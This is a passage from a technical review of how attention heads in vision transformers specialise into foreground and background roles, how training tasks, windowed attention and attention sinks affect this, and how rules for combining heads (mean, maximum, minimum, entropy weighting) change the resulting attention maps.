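The mean can be misleading too. A head that scores 0.9 on 40% of the images and 0.4 on the rest has a mean of 0.6, yet it favours the background in most images. It therefore helps to report the share of images on which the head's AUROC falls on the same side of 0.5. This share must be well above half to indicate a preference. With 100 images, a head with no preference has about a one in twenty chance of scoring on the same side at least 60 times. A threshold of 60 would therefore misclassify three or four of the 72 heads in a small model as specialists if none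 had a preference.

A head may not keep the same role across images, and heads that look alike on one image can differ in consistency. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) examined heads by their attention patterns and found one in the first layer whose role stayed fixed across images. Two others had patterns similar to those of an important head in the same layer, but were less consistent from image to image. These roles concerned patterns such as patches attending to themselves, so the finding doesn't show how often foreground heads switch to attending to the background.

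He and colleagues state that each head keeps its preference across all the images they analysed. Their evidence includes heatmaps for five images. They also classified each head in layers 9 to 21 by majority vote across images, and 78% of the heads in their full-attention encoder favoured the object. This percentage is weak evidence of consistency, because under a majority vote a head that favours the object in 51% of images counts the same as one that always does.

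He and colleagues also report the mean AUROC before folding, which is more informative. In the same layers of that encoder, the unfolded mean was 0.574 and the folded mean 0.623. Together, these imply that about 80% of the total absolute departure from 0.5 was towards the object and 20% towards the background. Stable background heads could account for the 20%, but so could foreground heads that failed on some images. The share of images on which each head favours the object would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report it.

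Repeating the measurement on other image collections doesn't show whether individual heads keep the same roles. In one study, the encoders kept almost the same order on PASCAL VOC, another photograph collection and charts, but an average over all heads can stay constant while individual heads change roles.

### Three groups of heads in DINO models

Yamamoto and colleagues provide better evidence of stable roles, although they set out to test whether vision transformers attend to the places where people look. They trained 36 models, six for each combination of depth (4, 8 or 12 layers) and training method (supervised or DINO). Every model had six heads per layer.

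The human data came from two eye-tracking collections. In one, 104 adults and children, half of them with autism spectrum disorder, watched a 77-second video made of 12 short clips of people. In the other, 63 adults watched excerpts from a set of 200 film clips that included dramas, cartoons and nature documentaries.

To compare a head with a person, the researchers showed the model video frames one at a time, blurred the head's [CLS] map, and took the brightest point as the head's gaze. They defined the distance between two viewers as the median distance between their gaze points over time. They used these distances to build a 32-dimensional space based on the human viewers and measured how far each head lay from the human median.

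The five best heads of the 12-layer DINO models were the only ones that did not differ significantly from adults without autism (*p* = 0.10). The best heads of the supervised models differed much more from these adults at every depth. The match was good for the dramas, weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films.

The brightest point of a map doesn't describe the rest of it, so the researchers grouped the heads by comparing whole maps. They used the layers whose heads best matched human gaze, which were layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer DINO models and layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer ones. With six heads per layer and twelve models, this gave 144 heads. For every pair of heads, they computed the cosine distance between the two maps (a measure that compares their patterns regardless of overall scale) and averaged it over the frames of the 77-second video. They then merged similar heads into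 clusters step by step. They applied 24 standard criteria for choosing the number of clusters, and the most common result was three.

| Group | Heads | Share | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or key-point heads | 24 | 17% | Mostly the face of the main character |
| Whole-figure heads | 92 | 64% | Entire bodies, with sharp outlines |
| Background heads | 28 | 19% | The rest of the scene, often the lines where walls meet ceilings |

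The clustering used no annotations, and the researchers named the groups by looking at their maps. They then measured how often the brightest point in the face group's maps fell on a face. On clips with marked faces, this happened about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults without autism. The figure was 85% on 875 photographs of animals. These heads also picked out the odd item in artificial displays, such as one shape of a different colour, so "face head" is too narrow a name.

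Across all 144 heads, the time spent on human faces in the video correlated at 0.75 with the time spent on animal faces in the photographs, so heads largely kept their roles across the two sets of material. This comparison covers only attention to faces. The researchers did not score the whole-figure and background heads against object masks.

It is not known why some attention heads come to focus on faces. In a sample of 1,000 training images, Yamamoto and colleagues found recognisable human faces in 98 and animals with recognisable heads in 388. They speculate that detecting a face is especially informative because one appears in roughly half the images. They did not test this by training a model on images without faces.

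The proportions in the table apply only to the 144 heads studied, half from layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer models and half from layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer models. None comes from layer 12, which most published DINO pictures show. The researchers chose layers for their similarity to human gaze, which may have favoured layers with many face heads. All the heads came from DINO models, so the same three groups may not exist in supervised models. The clustering also used video of people, where faces and bodies are prominent in nearly every frame.

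A single foreground score would not clearly distinguish the first two groups. A whole-figure head would have a high AUROC, but a face head that attends to the rest of the body no more than to the background would score low, like the modified head 2 (0.63). Someone who sorts heads by AUROC alone could mistake the most sharply focused foreground heads for weak ones.

A much smaller model shows a similar division. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers on the simulated view of a newborn chick in a chamber that contained one object. The training used no labels and made the model's outputs similar for frames less than a third of a second apart. In a model with three layers of three heads, one head in the last layer responded mostly to the background and another mostly to the object. Pandey and colleagues judged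 this by eye from heatmaps rather than measuring it. The object always appeared on a white screen, so the "object head" may just have responded to contrast. The example suggests that a split between object and background can arise with very few heads and very little visual variety, but one example can't show how often this happens.

### Why the best head's score is too optimistic

Many comparisons between models report only the highest-scoring head. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) made the broadest early comparison of this kind in *Teaching Matters*. They compared models with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained by six methods: supervised training, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3 (which, like DINO, compares views of an image), and MAE and BEiT (which reconstruct hidden patches). For every layer, they made 60% masks from the [CLS] maps, measured the masks' overlap with outlined objects in 5,294 photographs,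 and plotted the best head's score.

The best head's overlap levelled off by layers 3 to 6 in all six models. It then fell around the middle of the network in the supervised model and CLIP, where many heads concentrated their attention on the same few scattered patches. Walmer and colleagues suggested that scene analysis was complete by these layers, which instead contributed to the final decision. The patches resemble the outliers that Darcet and colleagues described a year later, which could offer another explanation. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT scored similarly to DINO, so alignment with objects is not unique to DINO.

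The choice of query also affected these results. When Walmer and colleagues replaced the [CLS] map with the average of the patches' maps, CLIP's overlap rose sharply in the last layer. A layer may therefore still attend to objects even if its best head scores poorly for the [CLS] token.

Finding the best head requires annotations, and the selection method affects how much the head's score is inflated. Suppose six heads each average an overlap of 30 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 from image to image. If their scores vary independently, picking the highest-scoring head separately for each image gives an average of nearly 43, although each head averages only 30. With 12 heads, the average is 46. Real heads tend to score well on the same images, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The inflation is larger for models with more heads per layer, so best-head scores can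 favour these models even when their heads are no better.

The comparison with human gaze has a similar problem. Yamamoto and colleagues took the five heads from each model whose attention was closest to human gaze, choosing from 72 heads in a 12-layer model but only 24 in a 4-layer model. This larger choice may explain part of the deeper models' advantage. It does not affect the comparison between DINO and supervised models of the same depth, because both have the same number of heads.

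Choosing one head for the whole dataset removes most of the luck, because the averages of the six equal heads over 1,000 images would differ by only a few tenths of a point. But if the heads do differ, a user without annotations still can't tell which is best. Suppose six heads average 45, 35, 30, 25, 20 and 10. The published best-head score would be 45, while a user who picked a head at random could expect 27.5. Copying the head's number from a paper helps only if the user has the same trained weights, because head 3 in one training run has no special connection to head 3 in another.

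A fairer test is to choose the head using one set of annotated images and score it on another. This estimates what a user with a few annotated images could achieve. For a user with none, the relevant score comes from a rule that needs no annotations, such as averaging all the heads or choosing one by its entropy. Publishing every head's score would show readers how much the result depends on the choice of head.

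## How training and architecture affect head specialisation

A model's published description usually gives its training task and the range of patches that each patch can attend to. Both help predict, before anyone plots a map, whether the model's heads will differ. They don't predict which head will do what, because that depends partly on the random initial weights.

### The training task

Walmer and colleagues averaged each head's [CLS] map over 5,000 ImageNet photographs for the six models they compared. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo-v3, which learn by comparing views of an image, the averages tended to be blobs in the middle of the frame. Heads in these models mostly follow the main object, which photographers usually put in the centre. MAE and BEiT, which reconstruct hidden patches, had more varied maps, probably because reconstruction needs information from every part of the image.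 The supervised model and CLIP again showed the scattered patches that many of their heads share.

Similar averages don't prove that heads are alike, since a head that follows faces and one that follows whole bodies could both average to a central blob. But Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, also found that contrastive training, which teaches a model to recognise views of the same image, makes attention much the same for all queries and heads, in contrast to training by reconstruction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) compared the 12 last-layer heads of four models and found more varied attention in MAE than in MoCo-v3, DINO or a supervised model. However, it measured how much each head's map changes with the query patch, which doesn't show whether heads differ from each other, since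 two heads could both ignore the query and still attend to different objects.

These results are compatible with the three groups of heads that Yamamoto and colleagues found in DINO models, because 92 of their 144 heads fell into one group. A DINO model probably has many similar foreground heads and a minority with other roles.

Changing the training task can also restore differences between heads that a change in architecture removed. An early example is EsViT, introduced in *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning*. It saves computation by merging neighbouring patches in stages and limiting attention to windows. When the researchers trained this architecture only on DINO's task, which compares whole views, the last-layer heads no longer focused on the foreground as DINO's do, and their patterns were similar to one another. The researchers then added a second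 task, which pairs each region in the student's view with the most similar region in the teacher's view and trains the two outputs to match. With this task, the heads' maps became more diverse, perhaps because each head did some of the matching.

The evidence about the heads comes from visual inspection, but the researchers also measured how accurately each model matched regions between two versions of a photograph. An ordinary DINO transformer matched 95% of regions correctly, the EsViT architecture trained on DINO's task alone matched 66%, and the same architecture trained on both tasks matched 91%.

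Supervised training can also produce heads that follow objects. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) trained a redesigned transformer, CRATE, on class labels alone. Each CRATE head uses one matrix instead of separate query, key and value matrices, and CRATE also replaces the small network that processes each token after attention. The researchers measured how well the best head's attention overlapped with outlined objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The small CRATE scored 23.9, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary supervised transformer and 27.0 for a DINO model. At the next model size, CRATE's lead over the ordinary supervised transformer fell from 9.8 points to 4.4.

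Swapping one component at a time showed that CRATE's attention design contributed more than its token network. CRATE's attention with the ordinary token network scored 22.0, while ordinary attention with CRATE's token network scored 18.4. These scores are lower than those Caron and colleagues reported for similar models, so scores can be safely compared only within each study.

A high score for the best head doesn't show that the other heads do something different. Yu and colleagues' evidence for such differences is four heads that they picked by looking at one image and then displayed on images of other animals. The heads appeared to follow legs, bodies, faces and ears. This suggests that the heads specialise by body part, but the researchers didn't measure how consistently each head followed the same part.

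### Which patches a head can reach

The best evidence on architecture comes from He and colleagues, because their two encoders differed only in their attention. On the SHS-Index, where 0.5 means no separation of object from background, the encoder with full attention scored 0.606, and the one with attention limited to separate windows in 28 of its 32 layers scored 0.577.

Public models show the same gap. Eleven encoders with full attention averaged about 0.631, and five with windowed attention averaged 0.585. The lowest full-attention score was 0.610, and the highest windowed score was 0.586. The five windowed models aren't independent, because four use the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder design with language models of different sizes, and the fifth has the same number of layers and heads. The public models therefore mainly show that the gap also occurs outside one small training experiment. The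 matched pair is better evidence that windows cause it.

The index doesn't measure how much the heads differ from one another, so a layer of 16 identical foreground heads would score highly. Most of the middle-layer heads in the full-attention encoder favoured the object, so much of its higher score comes from clearer foreground heads. A low score is more informative for someone choosing a model, because it means few heads separate object from background.

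He and colleagues then changed the windowed design in three ways to see what recovered the lost score.

They first replaced the separate windows of 64 patches with sliding ones, and the index rose from 0.577 to 0.588. A patch at the edge of a separate window cannot attend to its neighbour across the border. With sliding windows, each patch attends to the 64 patches before it and the 64 after it in the sequence, so the windows overlap and information can travel across the image over several layers. The change also roughly doubled the number of patches each patch can attend to, which may explain part of the increase. A later variant with sliding windows of about 64 patches scored 0.597, which suggests that window size is not the main factor, but it also had a different patch order and a sink, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

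The second change reordered the patches. A sliding window moves along a sequence, but the original order lists all the patches of one square window before starting the next. Near the end of a square, the sliding window therefore takes in patches from a distant part of the image. Listing small blocks of patches row by row keeps more neighbouring patches together, and the index rose from 0.588 to 0.600.

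The third was an attention sink. Softmax makes each query distribute all its attention among the patches in reach, even when none of them is useful. A sink adds one learned number per head, $b_h$, to the denominator:

$$a_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}^{(h)})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(s_{ij'}^{(h)}) + \exp(b_h)}$$

Here $s_{ij}^{(h)}$ is the score for query patch *i* and key patch *j*. The weights on the patches now sum to less than 1, and the rest goes to no patch.

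| Attention in the 28 layers | SHS-Index without sink | SHS-Index with sink |
|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | 0.577 | 0.579 |
| Sliding windows, original order | 0.588 | 0.597 |
| Sliding windows, row order | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| Full attention | 0.606 | 0.611 |

The sink raised the index in three designs and lowered it slightly in the one with sliding windows and row order. In at least 94% of the heads in the sliding-window models, the sink took a larger share of the attention to background patches than of the attention to object patches. It took at most 4.6% of the attention that background patches would otherwise have received.

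He and colleagues trained each design only once, and the table shows the scores after 8,000 of 10,000 training steps. The gap between full attention and separate windows was at least 0.028 at all five checkpoints, but the benefit of row order was much less stable. At 6,000 steps, the row-order model without a sink scored 0.586, below the 0.590 of the model with the original order, and adding a sink to the row-order model raised its score by 0.011. An encoder with separate windows will therefore probably separate object and background less well, but confirming the smaller differences in the table would take more training runs.

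### Does a higher index mean a better model?

He and colleagues attached each encoder to a small language model and tested the pair on 22 benchmarks of image and video understanding. Across eight designs, the SHS-Index correlated with the average benchmark score at 8,000 steps (*r* = 0.858, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). At 10,000 steps the correlation was 0.66 and no longer statistically significant, although the researchers had corrected a scoring fault in one benchmark only for the 8,000-step results.

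The researchers don't interpret the correlation as causal. They tested every design with a single random seed and a language model with half a billion parameters. They also warn against using the index to predict progress within a training run. Between 2,000 and 8,000 steps, the full-attention model's index fell from 0.627 to 0.606 while its benchmark average rose from 21.4 to 39.2.

Another explanation for the correlation is that letting attention reach farther improves both the index and the benchmark score. Across the eight designs other than full attention with a sink, the rank correlation with the score on image tasks was 0.857 for the index and 0.833 for the average distance over which patches attended. Eight models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

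Adding a sink to full attention raised the index to 0.611, the highest of the designs compared, but lowered the average on 20 image tasks from 40.92 to 39.95. He and colleagues suggest that the sink pushed too many heads towards the foreground. The share of heads favouring the object rose from 78% to 82%, which would leave fewer heads to represent the background. This small shift from one training run supports the explanation only weakly.

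### Training heads to attend to different regions

In the work described so far, any specialisation was a by-product of training for something else. Nozawa and colleagues tried to produce it directly by adding two terms to DINOv2's training loss. They trained their main model, which had 16 heads per layer and four registers, on ImageNet without labels.

The inside-focus loss teaches the model to represent part of an image using only the heads that attend to that part. It works as follows:

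1. Choose a random box in the image, covering between 5% and 32% of its area.
2. Cut out the box and give only that crop to the teacher.
3. Give the student the whole image, and find the five heads in its last attention layer that attend most strongly to the box.
4. Set the outputs of the other eleven heads to zero, and multiply the outputs of the chosen five by 16/5 to compensate.
5. Train the student's output to match the teacher's.

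Steps 3 and 4 use an existing technique called prompt-guided head selection. If $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the output probabilities of the teacher and the student, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\sum_c P_t(c \mid \text{crop})\,\log P_s(c \mid \text{whole image, heads chosen for the box})$$

where *c* runs over the output categories, which training creates without labels. A selected head that attends to the rest of the image brings in information that the teacher never received, so the loss favours heads that concentrate on the box.

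The outside-focus loss swaps the two regions. The teacher receives the image with the box masked, and the student uses the five heads that attend most strongly to the area outside the box. This encourages some heads to represent what remains when part of the image, often part of the main object, is missing. When both losses are used, each has a weight of 0.05, and the weight of the ordinary DINO loss falls from 1 to 0.9.

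The heads became more selective. Their mean entropy fell from 0.88 to 0.75, while the entropy of the averaged map barely changed. The difference between these two entropies measures how much the heads differ, because it is zero when every head has the same map. It rose about fourfold, from 0.042 to 0.167.

The map averaged across heads also located objects better. Its overlap score rose from 63.67 to 67.29 on outlined ImageNet photographs and from 58.10 to 60.68 on PASCAL VOC. The ImageNet score rose by 1.0 point in a smaller model and by 4.2 points in a larger one.

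So specialised heads can still produce a good average. In a photograph of doughnuts, every head of the ordinary model attended at least partly to the box behind them, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the heads share. In the new model, several heads each attended mainly to one doughnut, so their average covered more of the doughnuts than any single head did. Another head attended to the box and avoided the doughnuts. Heads like that one lower the contrast of the average, so specialisation improves the average only if enough heads together cover the objects.

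Neither loss clearly improved this model on its own, with scores of 63.93 for inside-focus and 63.65 for outside-focus. The inside-focus loss improved accuracy near the edges of the image but reduced it in the centre. The outside-focus loss improved accuracy in a ring around the centre but also reduced it in the centre itself. Using both losses kept most of the gains and made the drop in the centre much smaller.

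Without registers, however, the ordinary model scored only 51.94. Either loss alone raised the score to at least 60, and both together raised it to 65.77. Some of that improvement may come from correcting the bright outlier patches that registers would remove, rather than from dividing the image better among the heads.

The training losses slightly reduced classification accuracy. When Nozawa and colleagues classified each ImageNet photograph by its most similar training images, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. With a trained linear classifier, it fell from 82.6% to 81.8%. Training also took almost twice as long. Selecting two heads, two layers earlier, reduced the drops in accuracy to 0.7 and 0.4 points and gave an overlap score of 67.85. They had expected this to help because the two remaining layers could pass the focused information on to the [CLS] token.

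### Content and position

Heads can divide an image by content or by position. A head specialised by content attends to an object, a face or the background wherever it appears, while one specialised by position attends more to part of the frame, such as the lower left, whatever is there.

Nozawa and colleagues produced mainly a division by position. They averaged each head's map over the ImageNet validation photographs. With the inside-focus loss, the bright regions fell in different places for different heads, and with the outside-focus loss, some heads avoided the centre. The researchers argue that the model keeps DINOv2's division by content and adds one by position. They base this on example maps and did not score individual heads against object outlines, so it is unclear how much each division contributes.

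A head that favours the left side of the frame is neither a foreground head nor a background head, but it still raises the SHS-Index. A rise in the index could therefore come from heads dividing the image by position or into foreground and background.

Walmer and colleagues found heads that attend to a patch at a fixed offset from the query patch, such as the one just above it. To reveal these heads, they shifted each attention map so that its query patch was in the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. All six models had such heads, so one can expect them whatever the training task. Walmer and colleagues think these heads let the model check how neighbouring features are arranged. Finding them requires the maps of patch queries, because the [CLS] token has no position in the grid.

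### How heads that start alike come to differ

The heads in an ordinary transformer have no roles assigned in advance. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how differences between heads can arise, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

In their model, the input is a sequence of tokens, of which exactly one matters. That token contains a signal added to random noise, and all the others are pure noise. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions, in proportions that vary from one sequence to the next. The network has to output the relevant token. It has a single attention layer, in which each head *h* consists of one learned vector $k_h$, and the output is the plain average of the *H* heads:

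$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)^\top X$$

The rows of *X* are the tokens. Each head compares its vector with every token and gives more weight to those that match.

If the signal has a non-zero average, all the heads first move towards it together, because this is the quickest way to reduce the error. They then stay alike for a while before taking on separate roles, because identical heads would receive identical updates and only the small random differences between them can grow. The time they take to separate increases with the logarithm of the number of values in each token. In one simulation with 10,000 values per token, the heads began to move towards the average at about time 1 and to separate at about time 10.

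The heads then specialise in steps, starting with the direction in which the signal varies most. Suppose there are four heads and two hidden directions, one stronger than the other, and each direction can contribute positively or negatively. The heads first split into two groups, one for each sign of the stronger direction. Each group later splits by the sign of the weaker direction, which leaves one head for each of the four combinations.

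Each head has therefore learned a mixture of directions rather than a single feature. When Sagitova and colleagues trained heads to detect handwritten digits, individual heads also mixed several digits. A name such as "face head" may describe only part of what a real head responds to.

Some heads can remain redundant or poorly matched to the signal. Softmax still makes these heads distribute all their attention, so they add noise to the average. Giving each head a fixed weight doesn't solve this, because different heads are unhelpful for different inputs. An extra term in the softmax denominator, like the sink in He and colleagues' encoders, lets a head contribute almost nothing when no token matches. In the theoretical model this reduces the error, especially when the signal is strong and varies in sign. The effect depends on the model's assumptions, and Sagitova and colleagues note that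 redundant heads are eventually harmless in some other theoretical models. A real vision transformer also has an output projection and later layers, which may suppress some of the noise.

The checkpoints of He and colleagues show a loosely similar sequence in a real encoder. In the middle layers of the full-attention model, 92% of the heads favoured the object after 2,000 steps and 76% after 10,000, so more heads came to favour the background during training. This does not test the theory, because heads that all favour the object may already differ in other ways.

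The theory doesn't by itself predict foreground and background heads. It assumes that one token holds all the useful information and that the tokens have no spatial arrangement. The heads differ in which version of the signal they respond to, but a head that attended to the other tokens would only add noise. The theory could explain a background head only if it included background tokens that help with the task, as grass can help a classifier to recognise a cow.

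## Combining the heads of one layer into one map

Making a single map from a layer requires a rule for combining its heads, called head aggregation. Most people take the mean. The main alternatives take the largest or smallest weight at each patch, or use entropy to decide how much each head counts. For the same heads, the choice of rule can affect whether the object or the background becomes brighter.

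### Five rules and their assumptions

Suppose a layer has *n* heads, and $a_{h,j}$ is the weight that head *h* gives to patch *j*, rescaled so that each head's patch weights sum to 1. Three of the rules work patch by patch:

$$\text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} a_{h,j} \qquad \text{maximum}_j = \max_h a_{h,j} \qquad \text{minimum}_j = \min_h a_{h,j}$$

Averaging the heads treats them as equally important. A patch can be bright in the averaged map because one head attends to it strongly or because many attend to it weakly, and the map doesn't show which.

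Taking the maximum across heads means assuming that attention from one head is enough to make a patch important. A single unusual head can therefore add a bright region to the map of a 24-head layer.

Taking the minimum across heads assumes that an important patch gets attention from every head. Each patch in the combined map is only as bright as it is in the head that attends to it least.

Entropy-weighted aggregation averages the heads' attention maps, giving more weight to heads with concentrated attention. It assumes that a focused head is an informative one. One simple version gives each head a weight proportional to $1 - H_h$, where $H_h$ is the head's entropy on the scale from 0 to 1. Under this formula, a head with an entropy of 0.85 gets 50% more weight than one with an entropy of 0.90. Weighting by $1/H_h$ instead gives it only 6% more.

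Lowest-entropy aggregation averages only the *k* most focused heads. It relies on the same assumption about focus, and the user also has to choose *k*.

Rescaling the heads first especially affects the maximum and minimum. Without rescaling, a head that keeps 90% of its attention on the [CLS] token has small weights on all the patches, so the minimum largely reproduces that head's map and the maximum mostly leaves it out.

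### A worked example with three heads

Take an image of four patches, where patches 1 and 2 are the object and patches 3 and 4 are background. The layer has two foreground heads, which attend to different parts of the object, and one background head:

$$(0.7,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1) \qquad (0.1,\,0.7,\,0.1,\,0.1) \qquad (0.05,\,0.05,\,0.45,\,0.45)$$

The table shows the map each rule produces, rescaled to sum to 1. Entropy is in nats (based on natural logarithms), and attention spread equally over four patches has an entropy of 1.39.

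| Rule | Combined map | Share on the object | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.28, 0.28, 0.22, 0.22) | 57% | 1.38 |
| Maximum | (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) | 61% | 1.36 |
| Minimum | (0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0.33) | 33% | 1.33 |
| Entropy-weighted | (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) | 60% | 1.37 |
| Two lowest-entropy heads | (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) | 80% | 1.19 |

Taking the minimum makes the background twice as bright as the object, although two of the three heads attend more to the object. Before rescaling, the minimum is (0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1). The background head gives each object patch only 0.05, so the minimum there can be no higher, whatever the other heads give. Each background patch gets 0.1 because the foreground heads give it at least that much.

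The mean has much less contrast than either foreground head's map but ranks the patches better. Each foreground head puts 80% of its attention on the object, while the mean puts only 57% there. But each foreground head also misses half of the object, so its AUROC, the chance that a random object patch outranks a random background patch, is 0.75. In the mean, both object patches outrank both background patches, so the AUROC is 1.

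That improvement requires the foreground heads to cover different parts of the object. If both had attended to patch 1, the mean would be (0.48, 0.08, 0.22, 0.22). The object would still receive 57% of the attention, but patch 2 would be darker than the background.

### Why averaging never lowers entropy

The three heads have a mean entropy of about 0.97 nats, while their averaged map has an entropy of 1.38, almost the maximum. Some increase is unavoidable whenever heads differ. Write $\bar a$ for the averaged map and $H(\cdot)$ for entropy. In the formula $H(\bar a) = -\sum_j \bar a_j \ln \bar a_j$, replace the $\bar a_j$ in front of the logarithm with the average of the heads' weights, then subtract the heads' mean entropy. The result is

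$$H(\bar a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h} H(a_h) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h}\left[\sum_j a_{h,j}\ln\frac{a_{h,j}}{\bar a_j}\right] \;\ge\; 0$$

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of head *h* from the mean map, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the entropy of the mean map is never below the mean entropy of the heads, and the gap between them, called the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the heads' average divergence from the mean map. The gap is largest, at $\ln n$, when no two heads attend to any of the same patches.

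The inequality also makes sense without the algebra. If we pick a head at random and then pick a patch according to that head's weights, the entropy of the averaged map is the uncertainty about the patch when we don't know the head, and the mean of the heads' entropies is the average uncertainty when we do. Knowing the head can't make the patch harder to guess on average, so the entropy of the averaged map is at least as large as the mean of the heads' entropies.

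The order of averaging and computing entropy therefore matters. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tables of data, calls it an error to average attention matrices across examples before computing entropy, because this systematically overestimates the entropy. Anyone who reports a layer's entropy should state whether they averaged before or after computing it.

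In the example, the gap is 0.41 nats. About 0.24 comes from the difference between the background head and the two foreground heads. The remaining 0.17 comes from the foreground heads attending to different parts of the object, which helped the mean cover it. A large gap therefore shows that averaging has removed information about the heads, but not that the combined map is worse at showing the object.

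Comparing heads in pairs gives more detail. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of heads in BERT, a language model, and plotted the heads so that similar ones lay close together. Heads in the same layer were often fairly close together. The same plot for a vision transformer could show whether a large gap comes from one unusual head or from several distinct groups.

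The gap also depends on how focused the heads are. Scaled entropy can't exceed 1, so heads that spread their attention widely leave little room for it to rise. In the models Nozawa and colleagues compared, the gap could be at most 0.12 in the ordinary model and 0.25 in the one trained to specialise. The actual gaps were 37% and 67% of those limits. The specialised model's heads therefore still differed more after allowing for the extra room, but by less than the fourfold difference between the raw gaps suggests.

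### How many background heads the mean can absorb

One background head in three weakened the mean without reversing it. With more background heads, the mean eventually favours the background. The share of attention on the object in the averaged map is just the average of the heads' own shares, so the turning point is easy to calculate. Let foreground heads put a share $p_F$ of their attention on the object and background heads a share $p_B$, and let the object fill a fraction *s* of the image. If $\beta$ is the fraction of heads that are background heads, the object stays brighter per patch than the background as long as

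$$\beta < \frac{p_F - s}{p_F - p_B}$$

In the example this is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 43%. A layer with 12 heads of the same types could include at most five background heads.

| Background heads out of 12 | Object share, mean | Object share, maximum | Object share, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 68% | 61% | 33% |
| 4 | 57% | 61% | 33% |
| 5 | 51% | 61% | 33% |
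| 6 | 45% | 61% | 33% |
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 33% |

The object fills half the image, so a share above 50% means the object is brighter than the background. The mean changes gradually with the mix of heads, while the maximum and minimum depend only on which types of head are present. With ten background heads and two foreground heads, the maximum still favours the object, because the foreground heads have higher peaks (0.7 against 0.45). If the background heads had the higher peaks, two of them could outweigh ten foreground heads.

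Taking the minimum across heads fails even without background heads. The foreground heads attend to different halves of the object, so no patch gets more than 0.1 from every head, and the resulting map is uniform.

The smaller the object, the more background heads the mean can include and still highlight it. For example, if an object fills a fifth of the image, foreground heads put 60% of their attention on it, and background heads put 5%, the mean gives the object more attention per unit area than the background until about 73% of the heads are background heads.

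The available counts suggest that background heads are usually a minority. They were 19% of the DINO heads that Yamamoto and colleagues clustered, and 22% of the heads in the middle layers of He and colleagues' full-attention encoder favoured the background. At those proportions, the object should normally still stand out in the mean, but with less contrast. But both counts pool several layers, so a single layer could have a much higher share. Real heads also vary more than the two types in this calculation.

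### The maximum with a cut-off

Much of the software for making these maps offers the maximum and minimum because of a method Jacob Gildenblat published in 2020, in a blog post on explaining vision transformers. The code is in a repository called *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, which Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates to 29 December 2020. It implements attention rollout, which combines the heads within each layer and then multiplies the layers together. Gildenblat added a choice of mean, maximum or minimum for combining the heads, and a "discard ratio", the share of weights, starting with the lowest, to set to zero in every layer. He wrote that the minimum, or the maximum with discarding, seemed to work better than the mean. The repository supports this with example pictures, not measurements.

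Others have used this recipe anyway. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used Gildenblat's code to explain a DeiT model, discarding 80% of the attention weights. It describes an example map made with 90% of them discarded as crisper and more informative. The explanation library documented in OpenXAIProject's *attn rollout* also has a discarding step and a setting for combining heads.

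Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) made an early attempt to measure the difference on medical images in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*. They trained a base-sized vision transformer to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other infections and healthy lungs, and it classified 95.4% of the test images correctly. They then built rollout maps for 300 images with each of the three rules and scored them in three ways. Faithfulness was the correlation between the importance a map gave to groups of pixels and the model's output when those pixels were removed. Sensitivity was how much the map changed after a slight change to the image, so lower is better. Complexity was the share of the map above a brightness threshold.

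| Rule | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Maximum, lowest 99% discarded | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Komorowski and colleagues took the maximum across heads rather than the average because the resulting maps were about as faithful and much simpler to look at. The averaged maps highlighted nearly the whole X-ray.

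The comparison can't show that taking the maximum made the maps simpler, because only the maximum maps had the lowest 99% of their weights discarded. In the four-patch example, a cut-off alone halves the complexity of both the mean and the maximum. Dividing each map by its largest value, as one might for display, gives (1, 1, 0.76, 0.76) for the mean and (1, 1, 0.64, 0.64) for the maximum. With a threshold of 0.5, both have a complexity of 1. Discarding the lower half of each map turns both into (1, 1, 0, 0), with a complexity of 0.5. The same cut turns the minimum into (0, 0, 1, 1), which is equally simple but highlights the wrong region.

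A fair test would apply the same cut-offs to all three rules, including no cut-off. It would also vary the brightness threshold, since Komorowski and colleagues note that complexity depends heavily on it.

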